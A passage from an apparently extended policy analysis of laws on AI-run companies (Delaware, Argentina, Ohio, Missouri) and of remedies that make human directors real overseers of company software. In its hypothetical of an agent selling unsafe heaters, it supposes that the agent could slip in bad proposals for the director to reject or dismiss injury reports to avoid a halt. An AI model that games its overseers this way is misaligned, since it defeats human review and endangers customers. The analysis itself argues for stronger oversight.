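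The Secretary of State, or a deputy, could suspend a participant immediately and order the AIC dissolved if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the participant was breaking the law or harming Delaware's residents. A participant could appeal to the committee, but not to a court under the state's usual procedure for reviewing official decisions.

This goes well beyond the human-director rules described earlier, none of which requires anyone to be able to stop the company's software. But the oath covers the applicant only as an entity. The draft does not require a named person to hold the passwords, nor does it require a demonstration, though the committee could make both a condition of its approval.

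Stopping the agent would also create a lot of work. When an AIC has no manager, section 81-301 requires the member to run the business until it appoints another agent. If Pellworth were an AIC and its member switched off the agent on Monday, the member would have to handle the next 2,000 decisions on Tuesday. The member could dissolve the company instead, but one with mild doubts about the heaters might prefer to leave the agent running while thinking them over.

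The rules on records may be more useful. The agent and the member must each document every action they take in a signed record. The participant must keep its records, including all of the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after the trial. At 2,000 decisions a day, Pellworth's agent would produce about 1.46 million records in a two-year test. An investigator could search them for the first report of smoke. An almost empty file of the member's own actions would be good evidence that no human had intervened.

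Each participant would have 24 months to complete its test. The sandbox would last 30 months from its opening, and the whole Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it. The state could take up to six months to set up the programme. If the Act passed on 1 March 2027 and the sandbox opened six months later, the sandbox and the Act would both end on 1 March 2030, so a company registered in June 2028 would get only about 21 months. Its duty to keep records would outlast the Act, and it is uncertain whether anyone could then enforce that duty.

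Ordinary shoppers would not deal directly with the companies being tested, because Section 8007 allows tests only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity. Pellworth could sell heaters to a hotel but not to a family. It would first have to give the hotel the name and contact details of Pellworth's member and explain that Delaware did not endorse the test. The entity-only rule protects the people least able to judge the risk of buying from an AI agent, though the hotel's guests could still get hurt.

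### Does the Argentine bill require a human?

Argentina's government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. Article 1 of the government's draft, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), requires one or more persons to form a company and contribute to it. A shareholder can be another company, so none has to be human, but an AI agent could not be a shareholder because it is not a legal person. The draft is more conventional than Stanciuc's description of the proposal, which says AI agents could own and operate a company with no shareholders.

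Article 14 introduces the *sociedad automatizada*, or automated company, which is a company of any type that does business through AI agents or other autonomous algorithms, without needing employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. It must state in its bylaws that it operates this way and include "Automatizada" in its name. The company is liable with its own assets for any damage its systems cause to others. Shareholders may set its capital freely, so those assets could be very small.

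Article 14 has no special rule on who runs such a company, so the draft's general rules apply. An administrator, the draft's term for a director or someone in a similar office, may be a human or a legal person. If it is a legal person, article 92 requires it to appoint one human to perform the role permanently. An automated company would therefore have a human as its administrator or as the appointee of a legal person holding that office.

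Parts of the draft are stricter than English law. In *Holland*, the man who acted for a corporate director escaped liability, whereas article 92 would make a corporate administrator, and whoever represents it, jointly liable for what its appointed human does. Under article 88, the office of administrator is personal and cannot be delegated. Under article 91, hiring somebody else to manage the business does not reduce an administrator's duties or liability. A court could reasonably apply the same principle to an administrator who leaves the work to an AI agent.

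A founder could avoid some of this by forming the automated company as a *sociedad por acciones simplificada*, a simplified company that the registry must register within 24 hours if its papers are in order. Article 256 lets the bylaws of such a company limit or waive certain duties that administrators owe to it, so the founder could give the one human in charge much weaker duties.

Articles 20 and 21 forbid anyone to act as a *presta nombre*, a person who lends their name to someone else, and make that person liable without limit for what the company cannot pay. They appear in the part of the draft about members, so they cover straw members but not straw directors. If Pellworth's investor put her shares in Mr Marsh's name, he could face unlimited liability, but these articles would not apply to him if she kept the shares and made him the administrator.

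### The representative and the promoter

The bill's most autonomous form of company, the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), has a human legal representative and a promoter, but neither gets much control. A set of technical rules called a protocol determines how the DAO makes decisions, and its members may hold their shares as digital tokens.

Article 260 requires a DAO to have at least one human legal representative, who binds it in acts that "require human intervention". The article gives this person no general power to supervise or suspend the protocol. The representative is liable only for harm caused by intentional wrongdoing, an abuse of powers, or a violation of the law, the bylaws or the instructions of the body in charge. The list does not include carelessness, but a claimant might argue that a careless representative had violated the law, because article 91 requires representatives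 to be diligent. It is uncertain whether that general rule would apply to a DAO.

A DAO's representative would not need to sign a nominee's private promise to act only on instructions, because the draft already makes following instructions a large part of the job.

The promoter is the person who signs the founding document and arranges the company's formation. Article 262 makes the promoter liable without limit, but only for obligations taken on to form and register the DAO. Once registered, the DAO takes over those obligations and the promoter is no longer liable for them. Someone hurt by the DAO's product a year later would have no claim against the promoter under this article. A company could apparently be the promoter, because the text requires only a "person" for that role but a "human person" for the representative.

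The draft does make a DAO's representative and promoter easy to identify. The founding document must name both, and the registry must record the representative's appointment. If the DAO has to register with Argentina's anti-money-laundering agency, one of its representatives must serve as its compliance officer there. These rules are useful safeguards against anonymous companies, but they do not require anyone to check the protocol's decisions.

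As in Delaware, the company's survival depends more on its software than on its human representative. The draft's special grounds for dissolving a DAO include permanent loss of access to the protocol, but not loss of the representative.

### The argument in Argentina

The government argues largely that the bill would make company law more flexible. According to Marval, it would move company paperwork online, add legal forms suited to the digital economy and let shareholders agree on most of a company's operating rules. Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee in June. Muñoz (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* that the objections concerned liability, state control, money laundering and jobs.

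The objection about liability seems stronger for DAOs than for automated companies. An ordinary automated company's administrators would still have to act with loyalty and diligence and pay for harm they caused through their own fault. A DAO's representative would be liable for much less. In both cases the company might have too few assets to pay a victim, and an agreement among shareholders does not protect people who did not sign it.

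The bill then stalled. *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026) reports that the government's allies revived the committee debate on 11 August. Later that month the government decided to amend the bill in response to criticism. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the main change would concern automated companies, so the rules on who runs them may change before the Senate votes.

Marcela Pagano, a member of the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), has proposed a rival bill, the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*. She agrees that the old company law needs modernising but argues that this should not dilute responsibility towards the public. In her slogan, she promises companies in 24 hours "but without ghost companies".

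Her bill would also allow automated companies, including those that software runs only in part. Each would need a human compliance officer living in Argentina. Under article 21, this officer would be responsible for the lawful operation of the automated system and for the company's obligations to the tax authorities, workers and consumers.

If the post stayed vacant for more than 30 days, limited liability would lapse for obligations that arose during the vacancy. Administrators and members who had allowed the vacancy would have to pay those debts themselves. The 30-day limit is much shorter than the six months in Singapore's rule, and would give owners a strong reason to keep somebody in the post.

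It would do less to make that person effective. Article 21 gives the officer a great deal of responsibility but no express right to inspect the system or switch it off, so the officer could become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. Article 23 does require the company to keep records from which the authorities can reconstruct important automated decisions, so a court might at least discover who really made the relevant choices.

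Under Article 20, a company that voluntarily registers its critical algorithms and keeps the entry up to date would gain a presumption that its officer was diligent. Registration would help regulators find out which algorithms companies use, but it proves nothing about the officer's work. The presumption would protect even an officer who had never read a report from the system, unless a claimant rebutted it with evidence. The bill would also require larger or riskier automated companies to buy insurance.

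### Ohio, Missouri and the ban on appointing software

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Claggett introduced in the 2025–2026 session, would instead bar AI systems from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity, and would void any attempt to appoint one. The Missouri General Assembly's *AI Nonsentience and Responsibility Act*, a House committee's revision of two bills, uses the same phrase. Both texts also declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood and forbid them to own property or marry.

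Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted laws against AI personhood. These laws do not necessarily prevent software from managing a company, because software does not need to be a legal person to do so. In Delaware's draft, the AIC is the legal person, and the AI agent is a manager chosen by the AIC's member. A state could reject AI personhood and still create this kind of company if it worded the statute carefully. Ohio's and Missouri's bills would rule this out by also banning AI from holding company office.

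The ban on appointing software would matter more for LLCs than for corporations, whose directors must already be human. But it would not require an LLC's manager to be human. Where state law lets a company manage an LLC, a founder could appoint a company as manager and have an AI agent make that company's decisions.

Voiding an appointment does not stop the software from working. An Ohio company could not make an AI agent its chief executive, as Anthropic's shop did, but it could probably still use the agent as a tool for the same work.

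The bills' oversight duties could have more effect. Ohio's section 1357.07 requires the owner of an AI system to maintain proper oversight and control if the system could reasonably affect people's welfare, property or safety. An owner that provides too little supervision may be negligent. The definition of "owner" includes any human or company that creates, controls, deploys or operates the system. It would include Pellworth, and perhaps the investor who wrote the agent's instructions, even though she holds no office. British law on shadow directors would probably not apply to her so easily.

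Section 1357.11 would give her some protection. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", meaning that they make the people behind a company pay its debts. The section would prevent this for violations of the bill unless the claimant proved that the company had deliberately inadequate capital, that its structure served to hide or deflect liability, or that the person behind it directly controlled decisions about the AI while using layers of companies as a shield. Investors worried about the third condition have a reason to stay out of supervision. The bill doesn't explain how this protection fits with her duties under the bill if she is also an owner.

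Missouri's bill places a similar duty on developers and deployers, who can meet it by following state standards based on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Where the state has no standards, they can follow the NIST framework. A business that follows either is also protected from punitive damages and criminal liability in cases of negligence.

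This gives a careful business more certainty than Ohio's general duty, but a company may be able to produce the right policies without giving anyone time to apply them. The Missouri text also needs correcting where it provides that wrongdoing by the developer shall not "impute liability to the developer", presumably a slip for "deployer". The rules would cover AI systems in use on or after 28 August 2026, with a delay until March 2027 for businesses that had already adopted a plan to comply.

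### Mr Marsh under each text

The table shows how far each text secures the four functions of a human director if Mr Marsh takes the human post in each kind of company and approves whatever the software proposes. In the Ohio and Missouri examples, he is the only director of an ordinary corporation.

| Text and post | Someone to find and serve | Someone to punish | Someone who uses judgment | Someone who can stop the software |
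|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware: member representative | Yes, through the registered agent | Mainly the member, which is an entity | No | Yes: the member, and the state can order it |
| Argentina: administrator of an automated company | Yes | Yes, if he is at fault | A duty, unless the bylaws waive it | He has authority, but may lack the means |
| Argentina: representative of a DAO | Yes | Only in narrow cases | No | No |
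| Pagano's bill: compliance officer | Yes, and he must live in Argentina | Yes | No | Not expressly |
| Ohio | Only through existing company law | The AI system's owner or user | A duty of oversight on the owner | A duty of control, with no details |
| Missouri | Only through existing company law | The deployer or user | A duty that written standards can satisfy | A duty of control, with no details |

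In Delaware, nobody would need to show Mr Marsh the quarterly minute that marks the heater manufacturer's safety certificate as "pending", because the agent could order the heaters on its own authority. If he signed the minute anyway, his signature would add nothing to the agent's powers. A hotel that suffered a fire would claim against the AIC and, if the AIC had too little capital, might try to hold its member liable. Mr Marsh would probably owe nothing unless he had done something wrong himself.

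He would be in more trouble as the administrator of an Argentine automated company. Signing the minute without reading the list would probably breach his duty of diligence, and he could have to pay for any resulting harm. An attentive administrator would therefore have good reason to ask for the certificate.

In a DAO, the representative could have the opposite incentive. If the body in charge instructed him to sign a lawful but risky contract for the heaters, he might be liable for losses caused by refusing. The law would protect him if he refused to do something illegal, but if he merely thought the heaters looked dangerous, he would have good reason to sign.

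As compliance officer under Pagano's bill, he would be responsible for the lawful operation of the system that chose the heaters. But if the company had registered its software, a court would start by presuming he had been diligent. A more careful officer would not get that presumption if his company had not registered its software.

The bans in Ohio and Missouri would not affect Mr Marsh's arrangement, since nobody has appointed the agent to an office, but the duties of oversight might. In Ohio, his habit of approving everything would be poor evidence that Pellworth had supervised its agent properly. In Missouri, the company could point to its risk-management file in its defence, and the dispute might then be about whether anyone had followed it.

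## Which rules could make the human director more than a signature?

Under most of these bills, Mr Marsh could keep signing whatever the agent prepared. Lawmakers elsewhere have tried to make directors like him do more, mostly because of fraud and money laundering. Most of their rules restrict who can take the post or impose harsher consequences for neglecting it, and only a few give anyone the means to stop software that runs a company.

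### Limits on the number of boards

A legislature can stop one person from serving as director of hundreds of companies. Section 165 of India's Companies Act 2013 limits a person to 20 directorships at once, at most ten of them in public companies, according to the statutory text in the Income Tax Department's *Number of directorships*. Dormant companies do not count towards the 20, according to lawx.in's *Section 165 of The Companies Act, 2013*, nor do foreign companies, according to LawBhoomi's *Directorships*.

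Under such a limit, Mr Marsh would have to give up 280 boards. If he divided his 1,840 working hours among the remaining 20, Pellworth would get 92 hours a year instead of six. He could check about 1,100 decisions at five minutes each, and his chance of finding one of the 50 orders for dangerous heaters would rise from 0.5% to 7%. The limit would also make him more cautious. By the earlier calculation, he would stop serving once each company's yearly risk of ruining him reached about 0.26%, instead of 0.46%.

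But the limit doesn't make a director use the time it frees. The student who took £200 to direct his cousin's business sat on only one board, and an owner with 300 companies could comply with the limit by hiring 15 people as passive as Mr Marsh.

Research on busy directors is divided. Fich and Shivdasani (2006), in *Are Busy Boards Effective Monitors?*, found weaker profits at large American companies where most outside directors held three or more board seats. Ferris, Jagannathan and Pritchard (2003), in *Too Busy to Mind the Business?*, found no sign that such directors shirked their duties, and concluded that the evidence did not support limits on the number of seats a director may hold. Both studies cover people with a handful of seats at listed companies, so they provide little evidence about someone who holds 300 directorships.

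Singapore considered and rejected a cap on the number of nominee directorships that people without certain qualifications or training could hold. Its company registry, the Accounting and Corporate Regulatory Authority (ACRA), consulted on the cap in 2022, as Lim (2023) explained in *New Bill to strengthen measures against misuse of companies*. Lim, an ACRA official, was replying to a newspaper reader alarmed by a report of one resident linked to 185 companies.

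The government dropped the idea in 2024. In the parliamentary debate transcribed in *Corporate Service Providers Bill* (2024), the minister Indranee Rajah called a fixed limit a blunt tool that would exclude people able to handle more directorships. She added that bad actors would get round it and that companies might have to pay for more directors. One member of parliament had mentioned a nominee who was a director of 980 companies. Under India's limit, those companies would have needed 49 directors. A determined agency could probably find that many, but each would be another person who might ask questions or talk to the police.

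### Licences for professional directors

The Cayman Islands let a person sit on any number of boards but require a licence from those who sit on many. According to Harneys' *The Cayman Islands Director Registration Licensing Act*, a 2014 law requires only registration from someone who directs fewer than 20 "covered entities" and classes an individual with 20 or more as a professional director. Registration costs US$854 a year. Professional directors need a licence and about $1 million of insurance, according to *Director Registration and Licensing* (2026), an unofficial summary.

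The insurance may be the most useful condition. If Mr Marsh had to carry it, Pellworth's liquidator could recover more than his £200,000 in savings. A family whose house had burned down would benefit only indirectly, as one of the company's creditors. The regulator could also revoke a director's licence without first proving that the director caused a loss.

The law covers very few companies. It applies only to directors of regulated mutual funds and certain securities businesses, according to the *Director Registration and Licensing Bill FAQs* (2017) from the Cayman Islands Monetary Authority (CIMA). Mourant Ozannes' *CIMA's Director Registration and Licensing Regime* confirms that directors of other Cayman companies need no licence, so a household-goods business like Pellworth would fall outside the law.

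Publicly known enforcement mostly concerns paperwork. CIMA gave directors who missed the first deadline in September 2014 until the end of November to apply, according to its *Directors Registration and Licensing Law 2014* (2017). In 2025 it offered a 30-day amnesty to registered directors who were behind on their fees, according to Maples Group's *Cayman Islands Director Registration* (2025). CIMA evidently tries to keep its list complete, but a registered director who pays on time can still miss the last page of a report, as the *Weavering* directors did.

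### Vetting nominees and naming them

Singapore instead put the duty on the firms that supply directors. Since June 2025, nobody may act as a nominee director by way of business unless a registered corporate service provider has arranged the appointment and judged the person fit and proper. ACRA's *Corporate Service Providers Act 2024* explains that providers had largely created the problem by arranging for unqualified people to serve. A provider that appoints someone unfit faces a fine of up to S$100,000, according to Rajah (2024), in *Second Reading Speech by Indranee Rajah, Second Minister for Finance*. Putting the duty on providers is sensible because a few agencies supplied most of the nominees in the 2012 investigation.

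According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Corporate service providers to carry out fit and proper assessment* (2024), the provider must consider the candidate's competence, the compliance history of the companies he already directs, and how many directorships he holds. Mr Marsh's 300 directorships would therefore count against him but not automatically exclude him. The provider makes this assessment at each appointment. Afterwards the company must ensure that its director remains fit, so at Pellworth Mr Marsh would be assessing himself, probably on a form drafted by the agent.

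Before forming a company for a customer they have not met, providers must also hold a live video call with either a majority shareholder or a proposed director who is not a nominee. An AI agent that wrote to a Singapore agency to request a director would need a human to appear on the call.

Disclosure is the other half of the scheme. In March 2022 FATF, the standard-setter on money laundering, revised its global rules on nominees. Nominee directors must tell the registrar who nominated them and disclose publicly that they are nominees, according to Chia-Tern's (2024) *Opening Address by Mrs Chia-Tern Huey Min, ACRA Chief Executive*. The standard also lets countries license nominees or prohibit them instead. Singapore companies must now file these details in a central register, according to ACRA's *Registers of Nominee Directors Guidance for Companies*. The public can see which directors are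 nominees, but only the authorities can see who nominated them.

A bank could then question a company more closely if its only local director was a nominee. But the nominee label does not show which directors are straw directors.

Singapore's nominee rule might not even apply to Mr Marsh. The *Corporate Service Providers Act 2024* defines a nominee as a director accustomed or obliged to follow the "directions, instructions or wishes of any other person". Mr Marsh follows software, which is not a person. He may really be following the investor, but that is as doubtful here as it is under the British test for shadow directors. A legislature could close this gap by extending the definition to directors who habitually adopt the output of an automated system.

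The first results are modest. ACRA's *Suspended & cancelled registrations* lists seven providers whose registrations had been cancelled under the new Act by October 2026 and one whose registration had been suspended. Eight qualified individuals who work for them had also had their registrations cancelled or suspended. Together that is about one a month, compared with three every four months under the old rules, when there were 31 cancellations and suspensions between 2021 and June 2024. The list cites section numbers but not the facts of each case, so it is unclear how many of these providers had supplied unfit directors. FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) is based on a visit in July 2025, too soon after the Act began to test it.

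### Prison for careless nominees

Singapore's courts have had more dramatic results with an older law, section 157 of the Companies Act, which makes it a crime for a director not to use reasonable diligence. The defendant in the High Court case *Public Prosecutor v Zheng Jia* (2025) was an accountant who formed companies for foreign clients and served as their resident director. He failed to oversee two of the companies, which allowed them to carry out scams, according to the Singapore Courts' *A revised sentencing framework for breach of directors' duties for nominee directors*. The lower court had fined him S$8,500 in total. The High Court replaced the fines with ten months in prison and made imprisonment the default for nominees who breach this duty, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Revised sentencing framework sets imprisonment as default punishment for nominee directors* (2025) reports.

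Courts have since jailed people who supply nominees. In July 2026, a provider's former director received 32 weeks in jail for offences connected with a major money-laundering case (Singapore Police Force, *Former Director Of Former Corporate Service Provider Sentenced And Conveyancing Lawyer Charged*, 2026). In September, another provider's director received three months and three weeks, and an employee two months, for abetting a nominee's breach (Singapore Police Force, *Director And Employee Of Corporate Service Provider Sentenced For Companies Act Offences*, 2026).

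This law comes closest to punishing someone for being a straw director. Prison deters even people who have too little money to pay damages. Prosecutors also need to prove only a lack of diligence, so they could probably convict Mr Marsh over the heaters without showing that he knew about them.

The weakness is that something usually has to go wrong first. Mr Zheng's companies had already taken part in scams. *Jail for man who had firm opened in his name* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that a soldier was jailed for 11 months in September 2026 after scam proceeds of US$274,945 went into the account of a company of which he was sole director and shareholder. Before any serious harm, the authorities have mostly pursued directors for neglected filings. Chia-Tern counted eight prosecutions of nominees between 2023 and July 2024, for failures such as not holding annual meetings or not filing annual returns,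 which an AI agent would file on time for Pellworth.

### Certificates and named managers

Another approach is to make a named person vouch for specific statements. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it is not misleading, and that they have evaluated the company's controls over the information they receive.

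The phrase "to their knowledge" allows a defence of ignorance. Richard Scrushy, who had run the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the Act. He argued that subordinates had hidden a vast accounting fraud from him. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after the Act passed in 2002, companies manipulated their accounting entries less but manipulated real business decisions more to reach profit targets. The Act changed many things at once, so the study cannot isolate the effect of a signature.

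In many companies junior managers now sign certificates that their superiors rely on when signing their own. At Pellworth the agent could supply all the certificates the director relies on. A certificate would be more useful if it covered an act that somebody could check. It was easy to prove, for instance, that Ms Zhang's addresses were false. If Mr Marsh had to certify that he had personally switched off the agent's payments in a test on 3 March, the bank's records could show if he was lying.

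Under Britain's Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, a regulator approves each senior manager in advance, and a written statement sets out what that person is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

A British banking case is quite close to the supervision of software. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed badly. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for accepting a supplier's assurances about the system without enough checking. The regulator expected him to ask better questions of the people who wrote the code, not to have written it himself.

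In the same regulator's 2020 evaluation of the regime, most firms reported that it had improved behaviour, but firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator so. Approval in advance would stop a man who sits on 300 boards more reliably than a certificate would. But it requires a regulator that knows the business, and nobody supervises online shops in that way. Without real powers, the named manager would be what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

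### Capital and insurance

Rules about a company's money can help victims get paid even if Mr Marsh does nothing more than sign. A British public company needs share capital of at least £50,000, while a private company like Pellworth can start with £1. A German GmbH needs €25,000. Minimum capital is a weak protection because the company may spend it. Pellworth could receive £50,000 and spend it all on saucepans the next day. Delaware's draft is better in this respect because it would require the company to keep a minimum amount of cash for as long as it operates.

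Compulsory insurance gives victims a better chance of being paid. British employers must already carry at least £5 million of cover for injuries to their staff, and a 2010 Act lets the victim of an insolvent company claim directly from its insurer. Lawmakers could extend this model to injuries that AI-run companies cause to the public. Pagano's bill in Argentina would require cover for larger or riskier automated companies.

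Premiums also rise with the size of the possible harm, unlike Mr Marsh's fear of damages. In the earlier calculation, each company had a 0.1% yearly chance of a ruinous failure. If a failure costs other people £1 million, a fair premium is £1,000 a year before the insurer's own costs. If it costs £100 million, the premium is £100,000, and the investor would have to consider whether selling heaters was worth it. The insurer would have good reason to ask for the safety certificate that Mr Marsh never looked at.

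How much insurance helps depends on the policy. An insurer may exclude decisions made by AI, cap its payments below the cost of the harm, or refuse cover if hundreds of companies use the same agent and could fail together. Once insured, the investor may also care less about preventing accidents. Mr Marsh can remain a straw director, since he only has to let the agent buy the policy.

### Rules about control itself

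None of these remedies would let Mr Marsh stop the agent. To do so, he would need access to its accounts and systems, enough knowledge to use that access, and authority that the investor could not immediately remove.

Financial regulation already requires something similar. Since 2018, European Union rules on algorithmic trading have required investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders. Compliance staff must understand in general how the algorithms work, and must either have direct access to the kill functionality or be able at any time to reach someone who does. The EU's AI Act will impose comparable duties for high-risk systems from December 2027. Delaware's draft would require applicants to swear that they can terminate their agent. These duties fall on firms and applicants rather than on a named director.

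Directors need to understand the software as much as they need a way to switch it off. In August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of its eight servers. Old code on the eighth sent millions of unwanted orders to the market for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails about the fault before trading opened, and nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers. If specialists can make these mistakes, giving Mr Marsh a password to keep in his drawer is not much of a safeguard.

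A regular drill would be a better test. Mr Marsh would have to suspend the agent without its help, confirm with the bank that payments had stopped, and keep essential work such as refunds going for a day. None of the bills described earlier requires this or stops an owner from dismissing a director for using the switch. German stock corporations offer a partial model, because their directors can lose office early only for serious cause.

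A second kind of rule would require records of what the human refused or changed. British companies must keep minutes of directors' meetings for ten years, but minutes mostly record what the board approved. Zhao's proposal would go further by having boards disclose how they responded to AI suggestions. Delaware's draft would also go further, by requiring a signed record of each action from the company's member.

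Refusals are easy to fake. Mr Marsh could reject one proposal a month, and the agent could include a bad one for him to reject. A director who approves nearly everything may also be reviewing it properly. Records would be more convincing if Mr Marsh had to write down his own view before seeing the agent's, as participants did in the aircraft experiment. That takes time, so it is practical only for a few decisions.

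Company law already reserves some decisions for humans. Section 179 of India's Companies Act lists powers that the board must exercise at a meeting, including approving the accounts and diversifying the business. A German stock corporation must specify types of transaction that need its supervisory board's consent. In Britain, a private company can reduce its share capital without going to court only if every director signs a statement that the company can pay its debts. A director who signs without reasonable grounds commits a crime.

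These lists protect shareholders and creditors, so they focus on money. A list for Pellworth would need to include new kinds of product that could injure someone, changes to the agent's instructions or spending limits, and any decision to keep selling a product after a customer reports an injury. The last item is particularly valuable because it covers omissions: if sales stop automatically until a human approves them, the agent can't keep selling just by not raising the question. The software that stops sales would have to be separate from the agent, or the agent might dismiss the report of smoke before it stopped sales.

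Fifty such approvals a year at 90 minutes each would take 75 hours per company. Mr Marsh could manage that with 20 boards, but not with 300. A short list therefore works only alongside some limit on his other commitments. Even then, he could sign all fifty in a minute, because the law can require his approval and leave him time to consider each decision, but has no direct way to make him do so.

### Cost, unwilling directors and easier countries

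Most companies are small and ordinary, and each of these rules costs them something. In the Singapore debate Lim Biow Chuan, a member of parliament and lawyer, warned that small family businesses would end up paying for stricter checks. Rajah replied that the new duties were mostly things providers should already be doing. If Mr Marsh were limited to 20 boards at £500 each, he would earn £10,000 a year. To earn £40,000 he would have to charge each company £2,000. Pellworth can probably afford the extra £1,500, but a company that only holds a patent has no reason to pay it. One answer is to exempt dormant companies, as India does. Another is to apply the control rules only where software can commit the company without a human's approval.

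Stricter rules may also drive away directors, and the case of Michelle Wong shows why. She worked for a Singapore provider and became a nominee director of its clients for S$150 a company. According to *Jobless woman stuck with company directorships she cannot legally quit* (Rakshika, 2026), she left the provider in April 2025 but was still listed as a director of 15 of these companies in June 2026, because a sole resident director cannot resign. She said a new employer dismissed her after discovering her directorships. Singapore is raising the maximum fine for breaching a director's duties from S$5,000 to S$20,000, according to *Notable changes further to the Corporate and Accounting Laws Amendment Act 2025* (Shook Lin & Bok, 2026).

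If people like Mr Marsh refuse to serve, the rules are working. But damages and fines may frighten careful people with savings more than careless people without any, so the post may go to whoever has least to lose. Prison, bans and licences are less likely to have this effect. Directors also need a safe way to resign. For example, a director who reports that he cannot supervise a company could be free to leave after a fixed period, and the registrar could suspend the company if nobody replaces him.

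The hardest objection to such rules is that companies will register elsewhere. *Where Do Firms Incorporate?* (Becht, Mayer and Wagner, 2008) found that, after *Centros*, people in other EU countries set up more than 67,000 British private companies between 2002 and 2005, and that minimum capital rules and the cost of incorporating at home helped to explain the movement. Founders who would register abroad to avoid putting up €25,000 of capital might well do the same to avoid having to appoint a competent director.

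A government can reduce the problem by basing its rules on what a company does in the country instead of where it is registered. Britain could require insurance from anyone who sells heaters to British homes, and the EU's AI Act already applies to foreign providers that put high-risk systems on the European market. Rules about who sits on the board are harder to apply to foreign companies. An international minimum for those rules, like FATF's standard on nominees, may help by leaving companies fewer places with weaker rules to register in.

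The table sets each remedy against the four functions of a human director, assuming that Mr Marsh does only what the rule strictly requires.

| Remedy | Where it is law | Someone to find and serve | Someone to punish | Someone who uses judgment | Someone who can stop the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on boards | India | No change | Slightly easier to deter | More time, which he may not use | No |
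| Licence | Cayman funds and some securities businesses | Yes | Yes, and insurance for professionals | No | No |
| Vetting and disclosure | Singapore | Yes, and the authorities learn who nominated him | Yes, and his provider | Only a check on appointment | No |
| Prison for lack of diligence | Singapore | No change | Yes, even if he has no money | Only through fear | No |
| Certificate or named responsibility | US listed companies; British financial firms | Yes | Yes, if he lied or took no reasonable steps | He has a reason to ask questions | Only if he must certify a test |
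| Capital or insurance | Capital for some companies; insurance for British employers | An insurer to claim from | Pays victims without punishing him | The insurer may use some | No |
| Ability to halt the software | EU trading firms; high-risk AI in the EU from December 2027; proposed in Delaware | No change | Easier to prove neglect | No | Yes, if a drill proves it |
| Records of refusals and changes | Proposed by Zhao; partly in Delaware's draft | No change | Easier to prove neglect | Reveals some of it | No |
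| Personal approval of major acts | India and Germany, mainly for financial and strategic decisions | No change | Yes, for what he signed | He has the occasion for it | Only for acts on the list |
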